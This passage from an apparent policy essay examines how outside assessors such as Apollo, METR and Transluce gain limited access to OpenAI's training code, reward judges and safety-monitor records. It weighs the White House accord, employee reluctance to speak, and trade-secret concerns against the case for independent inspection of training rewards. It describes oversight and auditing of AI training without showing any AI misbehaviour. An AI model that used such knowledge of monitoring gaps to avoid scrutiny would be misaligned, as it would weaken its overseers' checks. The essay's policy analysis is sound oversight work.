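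OpenAI's November agreements give each assessor different access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, checkpoints, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's access looks the most useful here. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it includes relevant code and the results and rewards of reinforcement learning runs, but only for agreed questions, models and periods.

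METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The terms that thezvi quotes cover checkpoints, rollouts and the records of safety monitors, but don't mention the judges' scores, so METR could learn much more about the monitors than about the judges. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see many transcripts from earlier training runs. They can ask for more and will publicly report any requests OpenAI refuses.

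Critics say Transluce's access isn't what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that it is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this access with METR's October proposal, which asked for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a finding.

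Time also limits what inspectors can check. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered far worse than a person's. An inquiry into rewards should need less judgement, because tracing a verdict through the code and re-scoring a random sample are fairly mechanical once someone has found the right code.

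The White House accord of 29 September adds little to outsiders' ability to inspect training rewards. Its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would check that their controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. An auditor could do that without opening the reward code. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and names no common auditor or method. It also doesn't cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. A state-required audit, such as the one Illinois requires, would help only if it covered training rewards.

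Employees who build a judge know what it does and could fill some of the gaps, but they may be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, an inspector who can require answers will probably learn more than one who depends on volunteers.

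### Trade secrets and security

Developers have sound reasons to keep these records private. A good rubric is expensive to produce and easy to copy. Anthropic describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive, and says some of what it withholds could help malicious actors. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Encryption doesn't fully solve the problem, because a verifier who repeats part of a training run has to decrypt the weights first (*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, 2023).

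But developers have already let outsiders in on terms that protect most of this confidential material. In the review CNA describes, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for part of July and August. The researchers read internal code and documentation on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. An inspector could re-score rollouts under the same conditions, on the developer's machines, without taking a copy of the judge or its rubrics.

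A regulator's finding can also reveal much less than the evidence for it. For example, the finding that "an earlier version of the model supplied between 40% and 60% of the reward for general tasks" would settle claim D for that part of the training without revealing any of the judge's criteria. The developer might reasonably object that a competitor could learn something from the range, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have published more than that about the design of their judges.

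Confidentiality can also be too strict. Under the terms of the summer review, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't tell what was missing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, but a developer can't fix the source of a reward it has already used. An inspector should therefore take digests of the logs on her first day, before she discusses any findings.
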